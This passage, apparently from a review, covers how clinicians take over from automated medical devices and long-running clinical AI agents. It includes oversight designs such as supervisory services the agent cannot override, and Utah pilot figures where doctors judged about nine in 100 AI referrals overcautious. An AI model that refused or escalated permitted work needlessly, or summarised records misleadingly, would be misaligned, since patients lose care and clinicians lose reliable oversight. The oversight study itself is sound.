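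Driving experiments cannot reveal this problem because each participant's session lasts only an hour or two. Lowering the threshold for requesting help may make each night slightly safer, but if users then abandon automatic control, they lose all of its protection.

### Later systems

Medtronic's next algorithm gives automatic correction doses as well as basal insulin, and the company designed it to leave automatic mode less often. Carlson, Sherr and colleagues tested it with 157 people (*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, 2022). *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* reports data from 4,120 users of the pump Medtronic went on to sell.

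| System | People | Exits per week | Time in automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 670G, Forlenza and colleagues | 105 children | 5.8 | 81% (median) |
| Next algorithm, Carlson and colleagues | 157 adolescents and adults | 1.2 | 95% (mean) |
| 780G, everyday use | 4,120 users | 0.9 | 94% (mean) |

Age may explain some of the improvement between the first two rows, but adults and adolescents also spent more time in automatic mode than people of similar ages had with the 670G. The results do not suggest that the pump had fewer exits because it kept running in situations it could not handle. Time in the target range rose from 69% to 75%, time below it fell, and nobody had severe low blood sugar or ketoacidosis while using the full system.

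Users started 0.5 of the 0.9 weekly exits with the 780G, and the system started 0.4. Most research on takeover requests would therefore not cover more than half of these transfers, because the user took control without a request from the pump. The exits started by the system now amount to about 20 unplanned handovers a year for each user, which is a much smaller burden but also gives users far less practice at taking over.

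Data from 2025 and 2026 are mostly about glucose. *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents* followed 111 young people, of whom 46 had reached 24 months. Time in range rose from 67% to 76% when they switched to automatic mode and stayed about the same afterwards. This suggests the benefit lasts, but time in range does not measure how often parents have to get up at night.

The final fallback in closed-loop insulin systems has changed little. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, from November 2025, notes that all existing closed-loop systems return to the user's preset basal rate if they fail. Omnipod 5 also returns to this rate after glucose has been high for a set time. The preset rate is therefore a safety setting that the user rarely sees in action. If automatic control has been compensating for a poor setting, nobody may notice the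 problem until automatic control fails.

Counting exits from automatic mode also misses the times when someone has to intervene while the system stays in that mode. *Caregiver Burden and an Artifact-Associated Glycemic Instability Cycle*, an April 2026 case report on a child, describes how pressure on a glucose sensor can make it read falsely low. The system then suspends insulin, glucose rises, and a caregiver has to intervene. One case cannot show how common this is, but a log of exits might have no entry for a night when it happens.

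### When the operator is asleep

About a quarter of the exits from automatic control in Carlson and colleagues' trial happened at night, which the trial defined as midnight to six. Those hours are a quarter of the day, so automatic control ended about as often per hour while people slept as while they were awake. The average participant had one night-time exit about every three weeks.

Both Medtronic trials addressed this by including a second operator. The children had an adult with them at night, and Carlson and colleagues required a caregiver in the same building. They also excluded people with hypoglycaemia unawareness, who do not feel the usual warning signs of low blood sugar. An adult with this condition who lives alone has neither a second operator nor those warning signs, so the trials' good safety record may not apply to them.

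*Unsupervised home use of an overnight closed‐loop system over 3–4 weeks* reports that two adults with a history of hypoglycaemia unawareness had severe low blood sugar during the closed-loop part of the study. In both cases, the system had lost its wireless connection to the pump an hour earlier. Exercise during the day had probably contributed in one case, and in the other the user had apparently given too much insulin while changing the infusion set. Both adults recovered fully.

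The algorithm had predicted low glucose and suspended insulin before the connection failed. Even with a working connection, the system could not have reduced the dose any further or given sugar. Each patient needed to wake up and eat, or needed somebody else to notice.

A later trial protocol from 2017, *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, adds a layer of protection. If the closed loop fails but the sensor still works, the pump's own low-glucose function can suspend insulin. If the sensor is lost too, the preset rate starts within 30 minutes. This division is sensible because the simpler function does not depend on the more complicated one, but it does not solve the problem of waking the person.

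### Sedasys

During sedation, the operator is awake and in the room but has far less time. Giri, Firdhos and Vida (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Anesthesia*, review the history of Sedasys, a machine that gave the sedative propofol during routine endoscopy (examination of the gut with a camera). The FDA approved it for use with less anaesthetist supervision than usual.

Sedasys could provide mild to moderate sedation, but it could not manage deep sedation, clear a blocked airway or treat a patient who had stopped breathing properly. If these problems arose, a clinician had to step in immediately, because stopping an infusion does not remove the drug already in the body. The main safeguard was therefore to restrict its use to patients who were healthy or had mild disease.

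The commercial case for Sedasys was that it needed less of an anaesthetist's time, but anaesthetists are best prepared to take over when a sedated patient stops breathing. Giri and colleagues note that the staff who relied on the machine might lack the expertise to manage complications.

In a multicentre randomised trial, patients sedated with Sedasys did better than those given the usual sedation. The researchers measured low oxygen by combining how far it fell below a limit with how long it stayed there. The average was 23.6 percentage-point seconds with Sedasys and 88.0 with the usual sedation. An oxygen level two points below the limit for 12 seconds would give 24. Adverse events occurred in 5.8% of patients with Sedasys and 8.7% without, and Sedasys patients recovered faster.

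However, the comparison group received different drugs, a benzodiazepine and an opioid, so some of the benefit may have come from propofol rather than the automation. The results also cover only patients' oxygen levels and recovery, not how quickly staff recognised that the machine had reached its limit or what they did next.

The manufacturer later withdrew Sedasys from the market. Giri and colleagues attribute this to high cost, low demand, resistance from anaesthetists, and worries about safety and legal liability. Insurers also had no established way to pay for it. These problems suggest that uncertainty about who would be responsible in an emergency can harm a product even when its trial goes well, but they are not evidence that handovers failed in practice.

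### Automated anaesthesia

Full anaesthesia requires pain relief and muscle relaxation as well as sedation. In *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium* (2023), Nagata, Matsuki and colleagues randomised 120 surgical patients in Japan to an automated system that controlled one drug for each effect or to an anaesthetist who adjusted all three drugs by hand. All three effects were adequate for 87% of the operation with the automated system and 65% with manual control. No patient in either group had a serious adverse event.

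An anaesthetist continually watched every patient in the automated group. Nagata and colleagues insist that this is necessary because the anaesthetist has to respond quickly if a monitor malfunctions or the infusion line fails. The trial did not test whether anaesthetists would respond quickly to such failures. Its main outcome was the proportion of time with adequate anaesthesia, which is close to what the software was built to maximise.

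A system could get an excellent result on that measure even if a takeover failed. In a three-hour operation, a system that is on target 99% of the time is off target for 108 seconds. The patient will be fine if those seconds are scattered across small deviations, but may wake while paralysed if they come in one stretch because an infusion line has disconnected and nobody has noticed.

Because of that danger, the software gradually raises the propofol target when the signal from the brain monitor is unreliable, and it never lets the target fall below a minimum. In one patient, this fallback kept sedation deeper than intended for much of the operation.

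Results from other trials vary. *Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection* summarises a trial of 242 patients in which a closed-loop system kept the brain signal near its target for considerably longer than manual control did. In *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, a 2025 trial during burn surgery, the same signal was on target 37% of the time with automatic pain relief and 43% without, a difference that was not significant.

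Giri and colleagues cite a system for cardiac surgery that maintained anaesthesia without manual intervention in 80% of cases. They also report that AI-guided propofol dosing reduced manual interventions from 22 per case to 8. Intervention counts are a useful measure of workload, but they do not distinguish a small preference about the dose from a rescue.

Planned transfers have had little attention either. In *Prediction of surgery start for automated anesthesia using draping detection*, Ito, Mitarai and colleagues (2025) point out that anaesthetists still switch automated systems between modes by hand, and that research has largely overlooked this. The switch has to happen before the first cut so that the pain relief has time to build up. They found that staff began covering the patient with sterile drapes a median of 7.7 minutes before the cut, and trained software to recognise the blue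 drapes in surveillance video.

The software detected draping in 95 of 96 operations, with a median error of 19 seconds. But the standard deviation was 166 seconds, so a few detections were wrong by minutes, which would use up much of the warning time. The software has not yet controlled an anaesthetic. If it did, the anaesthetist would have one less task during a busy period, but would also lose one of the moments when they deliberately check what the machine is doing.

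Simulations in which anaesthetists have to notice that a closed-loop system is failing would fill the largest gap, and they appear to be scarce.

### Blood pressure control

Research on automatic blood pressure control is at an earlier stage. Sriram and colleagues tested their controller in a computer model, on a bench with a bag of saline, and in anaesthetised pigs. They measured how quickly the pressure reached its target, whether it settled there, and how much of the time it stayed within range. None of these measures involved a person overriding the controller, and the team left the comparison with human operators for future studies.

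In the pigs, a drug that lowers blood pressure kept it within range 94% of the time. Norepinephrine, which raises blood pressure, kept it within range only 57% of the time, and the pressure never settled. These percentages are only descriptive, because the pigs were having surgery during the trials, which disturbed their blood pressure, and the trials were not independent.

The norepinephrine result illustrates a difficulty for handover. If a device is off target 43% of the time during ordinary use, being off target is useless as a signal that a person should take over. The alarm would have to depend on something else, such as how long the deviation has lasted or whether the dose is still having an effect.

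Manual control is also imperfect. Sriram and colleagues cite a trial of patients in shock in which more than two thirds of hourly blood pressure readings were outside the target range. A nurse who promptly takes over from a controller that is performing poorly may therefore do little better at first.

### Surgical robots

Most surgical robots in hospitals, such as the da Vinci system, move only when the surgeon moves the controls. Researchers are trying to build robots that perform parts of an operation, such as stitching, on their own while the surgeon supervises. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) discusses two ways control could return to the surgeon.

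When the robot begins the transfer, it has to detect that something has gone wrong, request a handover as soon as possible and then give up control safely. An early request matters because the surgeon may have lost some awareness of the operation while watching the robot work. The surgeon can also begin the transfer, for example on seeing that a vessel is about to tear. The robot then has to yield safely and with as little delay as possible, even if it is partway through a stitch.

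How a robot can safely yield control depends on what it is holding. Stopping with a needle halfway through tissue might be reasonable as long as the tissue isn't moving, but releasing a clamp on a bleeding vessel could be disastrous. The surgeon's hand controls also need to match the position of the instruments before the surgeon takes over. Otherwise, the instruments could jump, for the same reason that a dose can jump when a pump's manual setting is out of date.

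In 2022 Nagy and Haidegger found that studies of automated surgical tasks rarely assessed handover. One reason is that much of the research used simple training exercises, such as moving objects between pegs on a board, where a failure harms nobody. Most projects also assumed that the surgeon would be watching throughout. Researchers commonly reported how often the robot succeeded and how long it took. When Nagy and Haidegger scored possible measures, they rated reaction time as highly as success rate, and they regard it as crucial for robots that must detect emergencies themselves.

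The robots have improved since that review, and testing may have too. But a higher success rate will not by itself make handover safer, because surgeons may watch a reliable robot less closely and get less practice stitching by hand.

### The devices compared

The times in this table are approximate, except for the 90 minutes that Medtronic specifies.

| Device | Who takes over | Time available | Fallback | Evidence on takeover |
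|---|---|---|---|---|
| 670G insulin pump | Patient or caregiver, possibly asleep | 90 minutes in Safe Basal | Constant low dose, then the preset rate | Counts of exits, with causes, including requests left unresolved |
| Sedasys | Endoscopy staff | Minutes at most if breathing stops | Staff manage the airway | Trial results cover oxygen, harms and recovery only |
| Automated anaesthesia | Anaesthetist in the room | Seconds to minutes | More sedative if the brain signal is unreliable | Some counts of manual interventions, but no response times |
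| Blood pressure controller | Nurse or doctor | Minutes | For norepinephrine, hold the dose briefly | Animal results cover control only |
| Surgical robot | Surgeon | Seconds if there is bleeding | Stop and yield safely, depending on the task | Rarely assessed as of 2022 |

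## Handover from AI agents that manage care over days or weeks

An AI agent is a program that pursues a goal by planning and carrying out many steps, such as booking tests, messaging patients and adjusting treatment. It may have managed a patient's care for weeks before a clinician takes over. By then, it has contributed to both the patient's situation and the record of it. An insulin pump or a surgical robot, in comparison, hands over one task, and most of what the clinician needs to know about that task happened in the past few hours.

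*Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes rules for when these agents should lose their authority and how a clinician should take over. The framework is conceptual and untested, and it sets no thresholds for any disease. Most agents in use still do administrative work, so there is some time to find out whether the framework helps.

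### A history the agent partly wrote

According to Liu and Liu, the risk depends on how long the consequences of the agent's actions stay unresolved, how many important actions it has taken since a clinician last reviewed the case, and how much its earlier actions shape its later decisions. Even a single action can create this risk. For example, if an agent asks a patient about bleeding, gets no reply, and writes "no bleeding reported" in its summary, the next doctor or the agent itself may take this to mean that the patient answered no.

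Omissions are harder to find. A pump's log shows every dose, but when an agent closes a task and this also removes the reminder for a blood test, the record may contain nothing on the day the test was due.

Mistakes also take longer to show. Lynn points out that a person in a self-driving car can usually see a bad decision at once, whereas a wrong medical decision may not become apparent for many days. A clinician who takes over in the third week may therefore have to question a decision from the first week that looked fine at the time.

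Good performance on individual tasks is only weak evidence that the whole course of care is safe. Liu and Liu cite PatientAgentBench, a 2026 benchmark for agents that deal with patients, in which agents completed 93% to 100% of tasks but scored only 32% to 88% on the quality of their triage (deciding how urgently someone needs care). In another benchmark, PhysicianBench, the best agent succeeded in 46% of 100 long tasks in health records. Newer agents will probably do better, but neither benchmark tests what happens when an agent's actions in one episode of care create problems in the next.

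### Recovery margin

The framework's central idea is recovery margin, the remaining opportunity to correct a patient's care before acceptable options run out. It has at least three parts. The last column gives some of the signs Liu and Liu suggest for a patient on warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too much warfarin causes bleeding and too little allows clots, so patients need regular tests of their INR, a measure of how slowly the blood clots.

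| Part | What it covers | Possible signs for warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | Whether the patient's body still allows effective treatment | Latest INR and its trend, bleeding, symptoms of a clot |
| Operational | Whether people can test, review and treat in time | Days until the test deadline, whether the patient answers, whether a reviewer is free |
| Epistemic | Whether there is enough reliable information to know what to do | Age of the INR, completeness of the medication list, whether the result belongs to this patient |

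The operational part resembles the time budget in driving. The epistemic part matters more here than in driving, because a clinician may have only a six-week-old INR. Liu and Liu treat a missing result as uncertainty, never as a sign that the patient is well. They also argue against combining the parts into one score, since a good score on one part could hide a dangerous shortage in another. For example, even with a perfect INR last month and a nurse on call, a patient is still at risk if nobody can reach them.

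An action that can be undone may still leave little recovery margin. Anyone can restore a deleted reminder with a click, but if nobody notices for a month that it is missing, the patient may already have bled. How much margin an action uses up can also depend on where the patient lives. Postponing a test by a week uses up more for a patient who lives three hours from the nearest laboratory than for one who lives beside a hospital.

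### Renewing and narrowing the agent's authority

A clinician who approves an agent's plan cannot foresee the patient's condition two months later. Liu and Liu therefore define a reauthorization boundary, the point at which the margin has shrunk or circumstances have changed so much that the original approval no longer justifies letting the agent continue. Like a takeover request, the boundary has to come early enough for a clinician to correct the problem.

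When a patient reaches this boundary, the software narrows what the agent may do. An agent that had been acting freely might first have to work within tighter limits, then only make recommendations, and finally leave all decisions to a person. A serious enough problem would stop its independent actions at once. With only an alarm, the agent could carry on as before until somebody responded.

A separate supervisory service, rather than the agent, triggers the handover. It checks deadlines, laboratory data and failed messages against rules that the agent cannot change. This matters because an agent that has misunderstood a patient may not detect any reason to stop, like the pump that carried on with the septic patient. The service would also keep a ledger of obligations, each with a deadline and a named owner. An entry stays open until someone verifies that the work is done or an authorised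 person cancels it and records why.

A takeover is complete only when a clinician has reconstructed what happened and accepted responsibility for everything still outstanding. If nobody accepts, the request goes to a backup while the agent's permissions stay restricted. The IEC alarm standard separates accepting responsibility from silencing an alarm, but it does not require a check that the person accepting understands the case. Liu and Liu propose basing the handover message on I-PASS and adding the agent's important actions and any safety checks that have weakened.

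Even if a test result improves, the agent regains its authority only when a clinician explicitly renews it for a stated set of tasks and a stated period. The weak point is the assumption that there is a clinician to ask. Liu and Liu acknowledge that when a patient's care is split between several institutions, it may be unclear who should accept the handover.

### From a postponed blood test to a takeover

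Liu and Liu illustrate the framework with a patient on warfarin whose INR has been stable and who is travelling when the next test is due. Following a clinician-approved protocol, the agent postpones the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last INR was in range, and closes the task. Each step is defensible, but closing the task removes the only reminder, nobody is responsible for the postponed test, and the patient may assume that today's INR is also in range.

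The framework is meant to catch this in time. The days in this table are invented, and so is the antibiotic.

| Day | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent postpones the test, with an approved deadline of day 14, and closes its task | The ledger keeps the test open, with a named owner |
| 5 | A doctor abroad prescribes an antibiotic that strengthens warfarin | Biological margin starts to shrink, but the record does not show it |
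| 8 | The patient does not answer a message | Operational margin shrinks |
| 10 | Four days remain and nobody has confirmed a test | The supervisory service narrows the agent's permissions and alerts the anticoagulation clinic |
| 10, later | Nobody at the clinic accepts | The request goes to a backup service |
| 11 | A clinician there reads the history, accepts responsibility and reaches the patient | Takeover is complete, and the clinician learns about the antibiotic |
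| 12 | The patient has the test and the clinician changes the dose | The ledger entry closes once the follow-up has an owner |

From day 10, the agent may not postpone the test again or change the dose, but it may still try to contact the patient, track the test and make recommendations. The patient keeps taking warfarin in the meantime, because restricting the agent's authority does not mean stopping treatment.

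The boundary falls on day 10 because the example allows one day each to find a clinician, reach the patient, do the test and act on the result. If the service waited for the deadline itself, the dose might not change until day 18. If the laboratory closes for a two-day holiday, the boundary should move to day 8.

In this version, the service stepped in because of a missing booking and found the antibiotic by luck. If the patient had booked a test for day 13, the service might have had no reason to act on day 10, and the INR could have kept rising for three more days. Liu and Liu include new medicines among the changes to watch for, but nobody had recorded this one, just as nobody had recorded the steroid in the insulin example.

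### Testing whether a clinician can take over

Liu and Liu propose interrupting an agent and measuring how well a clinician continues the care. Some interruptions would come at random, and others when the recovery margin seems low. In a cold takeover, the clinician has never dealt with the patient. In a warm takeover, they have taken part from time to time. Each would work with one of four levels of information:

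- the health record alone
- the record and the agent's raw history
- the record and a structured handover message
- the record, the message and further help in following the state of the patient's care

Researchers would measure how long the clinician takes to accept responsibility after the interruption, whether they reconstruct the history correctly and find the outstanding obligations, their workload, and the quality of their later decisions. This would show whether a slow takeover results from poor information or from the clinician's lack of earlier involvement. If clinicians do badly in cold takeovers whatever information they have, better messages won't help much, and the hospital would have to keep someone involved throughout.

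The comparison needs some cases in which the agent's account is wrong. Otherwise the structured message will probably look best only because it is quicker to read. A clinician who receives a summary with the line "no bleeding reported" may take over faster than one who reads the raw messages, but miss that the patient never replied.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

One of the clearest sets of published figures comes from Utah, where the state lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months, which came out in May 2026. During that time a doctor reviewed every case. Converted to 100 requests, the results are:

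| AI's decision | Doctor's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Refer to a doctor | Agreed | 19 |
| Refer to a doctor | Thought the referral overcautious | 9 |

The six renewals that doctors questioned are the closest equivalent to missed referrals. By the first doctor's judgement, the AI failed to refer about a quarter of the 25 requests that needed a closer look. A second doctor reviewed the questioned renewals and accepted most of them. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either doctor approved it brings agreement to 97% and leaves about two questionable renewals per 100 requests. This count is lenient because no second doctor reviewed the renewals that the first had approved. The sample was also small, and the reviewers worked for Doctronic.

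More importantly, the doctors judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) explains that a pharmacy dispensing record lacks laboratory trends and hospital notes. If a hospital stopped a drug last month, the old prescription may still look active, and the AI and the reviewer could agree on a wrong renewal. In Liu and Liu's terms, both have the same epistemic shortage, so their agreement cannot reveal it.

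Utah's medical licensing board objected to the pilot for a related reason. The board argued in a letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*, that every refill requires reassessment and that patients who are not reassessed may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. A series of renewals may be unreasonable even if each one is reasonable, much like the steps in the warfarin example. The pilot excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so warfarin itself is presumably excluded.

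The state's response includes something close to a reauthorization boundary. For apixaban and rivaroxaban, two newer anti-clotting drugs, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed a first supply of 30 days, a doctor's visit at about day 90 to check kidney function and whether the patient still needs the drug, and a review twice a year after that. Before each refill, the AI would also ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures, and refer the patient to a doctor if any answer was yes. A fixed date is easy to enforce, but it doesn't adjust to the patient's condition. If a patient's kidneys start to fail on day 35, the visit is still almost eight weeks away, and none of the refill questions is about kidneys.

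The company's authority grows in steps. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a group of medicines can move to the second phase after 250 prescriptions in that group, if the results are good enough and the office agrees. In that phase, the AI sends refills straight to the pharmacist. An error that affects one renewal in 500 would have only about a 40% chance of appearing in those 250 prescriptions.

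In the second phase, doctors would still see the 28 of every 100 requests that the AI refers, and they would probably consider about nine of those referrals unnecessary. One of Doctronic's founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That would save doctors' time, but it could also approve some of the 19 requests that the AI was right to refer, and the published figures do not show how many.

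A newer Utah pilot lets an app from Nolla Health prescribe acne creams without a doctor writing the prescription. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they go out, reviews those for the next 400 weekly after they go out, and then reviews at least 10% once a month. Late review is easier to defend for a cream that may cause redness than for a drug that may cause bleeding, since most mistakes with the cream can still be corrected when someone finds them. After a severe adverse event, pilots of this kind have to pause the AI's independent prescribing and return to full human review.

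### Conversations with patients

Systems that talk to patients pass on a history as well as a decision. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic typed their symptoms to AMIE, a Google system, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A doctor watched every conversation live and could stop it if the patient seemed to be at risk.

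No doctor had to stop a conversation, but with 100 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 3%. Clinic staff had screened out emergencies beforehand, so the study could not show whether AMIE would miss one. In one case, the supervising doctor stepped in with questions to rule out an emergency, and the patient did not have one.

The handover to the clinic was less reliable than the conversations. In 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians completed after appointments, they reported having had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary. AMIE was not connected to the clinic's records, so research staff had to email the documents. This probably did little harm, because the clinicians saw the patients anyway and could ask again. If an agent had been adjusting treatment for a month, clinicians who had not read its summary would have much more to reconstruct.

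Brodeur and colleagues also found that AMIE's uncertainty fell by a similar amount during a conversation whether or not its final list of diagnoses was correct. Growing confidence would therefore be a poor reason to skip a referral, as with the models that interpret single images.

Live supervision takes up a doctor for the whole conversation. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested having the doctor review the case later. In 60 scenarios with actors as patients, AMIE took a history without giving medical advice, then wrote a note and a draft message to the patient. The reviewing doctors accepted 93.3% of the messages, some after editing, and spent about 40% less time than doctors in an earlier study spent on full text consultations.

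That saving disappears if the system requires reviews too often. Each review takes 60% as long as a consultation, so five reviews take as long as three consultations. Doctors' edits during review also made the diagnosis worse in 21.7% of scenarios and better in at most 6.7%. Independent doctors approved of the reviewer's final decision in only half the cases, and they most often criticized the editing.

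AMIE asked about 64.2% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, compared with 40.0% and 51.7% for two groups of clinicians working under the same restrictions. But a reviewer who reads the note afterwards has to notice that a question is missing, which is harder than noticing a wrong answer, and then contact the patient again to ask it.

Other systems use different amounts of supervision. Brodeur and colleagues describe a French health insurer's chatbot, Mo, and agents from the company Hippocratic AI. A doctor must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. If 100 patients a day each receive ten replies from a chatbot like Mo, doctors must rate 1,000 replies a day. Hippocratic AI's agents do only low-risk tasks, don't make diagnoses, and hand over to nurses.

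### Overload and routine approval

Liu and Liu list it as a risk of their own framework that more requests for review could give clinicians too much to read, or get them into the habit of approving whatever appears. Participants in a qualitative study, *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, similarly thought that agents would take over routine tasks, but that staff would have to monitor and check the agents and would still be responsible for the results.

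We cannot tell from Utah's figures whether doctors approved renewals out of habit. The 91% agreement is consistent both with the AI usually being right and with reviewers having stopped looking closely. The reviewers did overrule 31% of the referrals, so they were not accepting every output, but nearly all of those disagreements were in favour of renewing. Ordinary care is also an imperfect standard, because covering clinicians often approve refills from a queue with limited review of recent tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, although it found little national data on how closely they look.

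Liu and Liu propose reviewing only at important points and, if there are still too many requests, giving the agent less to do or hiring more reviewers. They reject the cheaper option of turning off safety triggers. In an invented example, a clinic has 40 hours a month for reviews and 600 patients, 18 of whom need a change of treatment each month.

| | Review everyone | Review selected patients |
|---|---|---|
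| Reviews a month | 600 | 150 |
| Time for each | 4 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Patients needing a change who get a review | 18 | 15 |
| Share of those that the reviewer catches | 50% | 80% |
| Patients whose treatment changes | 9 | 12 |

Selecting patients works better here, even though three who need help never get a review. It would lose this advantage if hurried reviewers caught more than two thirds of the problems, or if the triggers were worse at choosing patients. Nobody has measured how many problems hurried reviewers catch, or how well the triggers choose patients, for a clinical agent.

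Making decisions seems to keep people in the loop, so a doctor who chooses the next warfarin dose during a review may be better prepared to take over later than one who only approves the agent's choice. Choosing the dose would make each review slower. Comparing warm takeovers after the two kinds of review would show whether any improvement justifies the extra time.

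## Testing handover, and when not to rely on it

Such a comparison, like any other test of handover, needs simulated or real cases, clinicians to take them over, and a way to score what the clinicians do. Testing the machine alone is not enough. Sujan and colleagues note that researchers have rarely evaluated healthcare AI in real use, and that when they have, people working with AI have generally improved less than tests on past data had suggested.

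### A simulated patient and a real pump

A nurse in a test needs a patient who responds to treatment. FDA describes a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which a computer model of the patient's body runs together with the real device. With the insulin pump, it could work like this:

1. The pump delivers insulin into a measuring instrument instead of a vein.
2. The model calculates what that amount would do to the patient's blood sugar.
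3. A signal generator feeds the result to the pump's sensor, as if it came from blood.
4. The pump adjusts the dose, and the cycle repeats in real time.
5. When the nurse takes over, the model responds to the nurse's treatment instead.

During the test, the nurse hears the real alarm and presses the real buttons, and the effects of a wrong dose appear half an hour later. But the test equipment can distort the result. If the equipment takes two minutes to measure the insulin and pass on a new reading, the pump will react later than it would at a bedside. FDA recommends measuring such delays and allowing for them.

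FDA generally expects a controller to be tested on a different patient model from the one used to design it. Engineers often design a controller around a simple model of the body, and if they also test it on that model, every simulated patient will respond just as they assumed. FDA also recommends comparing the test model's predictions with data not used to build it.

Developers can also simulate the pump and run thousands of cases without any hardware. This can identify cases to test with nurses, though it cannot show whether a nurse would cope. If 40 of 10,000 virtual patients reach a dangerously low blood sugar within 20 minutes of a fault, those 40 are good candidates for the simulation room.

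### Faults that participants do not expect

Nurses who know that a pump will fail within half an hour will watch it more closely than nurses whose pump has worked for months. A realistic test session should therefore be long and mostly uneventful. Researchers could tell participants only that the study is about intensive care, and explain the rest afterwards. In driving experiments, people took over about a second faster the second time, so each participant's response to their first fault is the most informative.

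The faults should also vary, because a nurse who handles one kind well may miss another.

| Event in the simulation | What it tests |
|---|---|
| The sensor disconnects and an alarm sounds | Whether the nurse can work with the fallback mode |
| The sensor drifts and no alarm sounds | Whether the nurse notices unprompted |
| The line comes out of the vein | Whether the nurse checks it before raising the dose |
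| A doctor gives a steroid without recording it | Whether the nurse asks about new drugs |
| Nothing goes wrong | How often nurses intervene needlessly |

Handover tests need to include uneventful sessions, because without them a nurse who overrode the pump at every opportunity would get a perfect score.

Staffing can change the result as much as the fault does. A nurse with one simulated patient and nothing else to do can give that patient full attention, as an anaesthetist does. To represent a night shift, the test should include a second patient, alarms from other machines, and a doctor who takes a realistic time to answer the phone. FDA recommends giving participants the same training as real users. An extra hour of coaching would make the device look safer than it is.

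Even a good simulation may miss errors that develop over months, such as those caused by complacency. For this reason, FDA suggests testing some situations during actual use. Researchers cannot deliberately break a pump that a patient depends on, but they can record how staff respond when a fault occurs on its own. These observations are valuable, but a clinical study may produce only a handful of them.

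### What to measure

| Measure | How to obtain it | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Record when the nurse arrives, identifies the problem and gives the right treatment | Help that comes too late |
| Understanding | Pause the simulation and ask for the current dose, the likely cause and the blood sugar in an hour | A correct action that the nurse took by luck |
| Treatment quality | Take the highest and lowest blood sugar from the patient model, and the time outside the safe range | Overcorrection after a quick response |
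| Needless intervention | Count dose changes when the pump was right | Too little trust in the pump |

Suppose one nurse gives glucose after six minutes, but gives too much and leaves the insulin off for hours, so the patient's blood sugar rises to 18 mmol/L. Another nurse takes nine minutes and then keeps the patient steady. The second nurse gave better care despite having a slower takeover time.

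Pausing the simulation also gives the nurse time to think, which could improve the treatment. Researchers could pause it for only half the participants and compare the two groups. FDA also recommends surveys after the test to look for complacency and automation bias. To see how much of the difficulty comes from the automation, researchers could have another group run the same infusion by hand, as Gold and colleagues did with manual drivers.

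The researchers should set the pass mark beforehand, based on what the patient needs. In the earlier glucose example, the nurse had 29 minutes and glucose took ten minutes to work, so the nurse had to finish giving it within 19 minutes. A participant who took 20 minutes would therefore fail, even if each step had been sensible.

### Why 30 successes are not enough

Suppose 30 nurses each take over once and all of them succeed. If the true failure rate were 10%, the chance of this result would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The highest failure rate *p* that remains plausible after *n* successes and no failures, at the usual 95% confidence, comes from this equation:

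(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

With 30 trials, *p* is 9.5%. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same answer, 10%. The study cannot rule out that almost one takeover in ten fails, and it would probably miss a rarer problem.

| True failure rate | Chance that all 30 nurses succeed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 2% | 55% |
| 1% | 74% |

Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take 299 takeovers with no failures, or 473 with one failure. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 would take 2,995 takeovers with no failures. The intensive care unit in Sujan and colleagues' study treats 1,300 patients a year, so even if every patient needed one takeover, observing that many would take more than two years.

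Even a low failure rate matters when handovers are common. In a study of 4,120 people using the 780G insulin pump, each user had about 20 unplanned handovers a year. If 1% of those handovers failed, the group would have more than 800 failures a year. Most would probably do little harm, because blood sugar usually changes slowly, but the same rate could be unacceptable for a machine that controls a patient's oxygen.

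Testing the same people repeatedly does not solve the problem. Ten nurses who take over three times each provide 30 takeovers, but only ten in which the failure is a surprise. If people fail because they are surprised, the study can rule out only failure rates above 26%.

Small studies are still useful for finding common problems. If a confusing screen causes one nurse in five to fail, the problem would almost certainly show up in 30 trials. Recording times as well as success or failure also helps. If the limit is 19 minutes and the three slowest nurses took 16, 17 and 18.5, nobody failed, but the designers have good reason to worry. To find rare failures, manufacturers would have to pool records from many hospitals after the device goes on sale.

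### What the FDA recommends

When a fallback mode requires the user to respond, FDA recommends that the manufacturer verify that users can respond and carry out the expected tasks. The manufacturer should also confirm that users understand how the device enters and leaves each mode, and what they must do when it does.

A more demanding recommendation applies if the instructions tell users to recognise a developing danger and step in to prevent harm. The manufacturer should then provide test results showing that relying on the user adequately controls the risk. For an infusion pump, the manufacturer would need evidence that nurses notice the danger and act in time, even if no alarm sounds. A line in the manual telling them to watch the patient and stop the infusion if necessary would not be enough. The septic patient needed this protection when the pump failed to detect that it had reached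 its limits.

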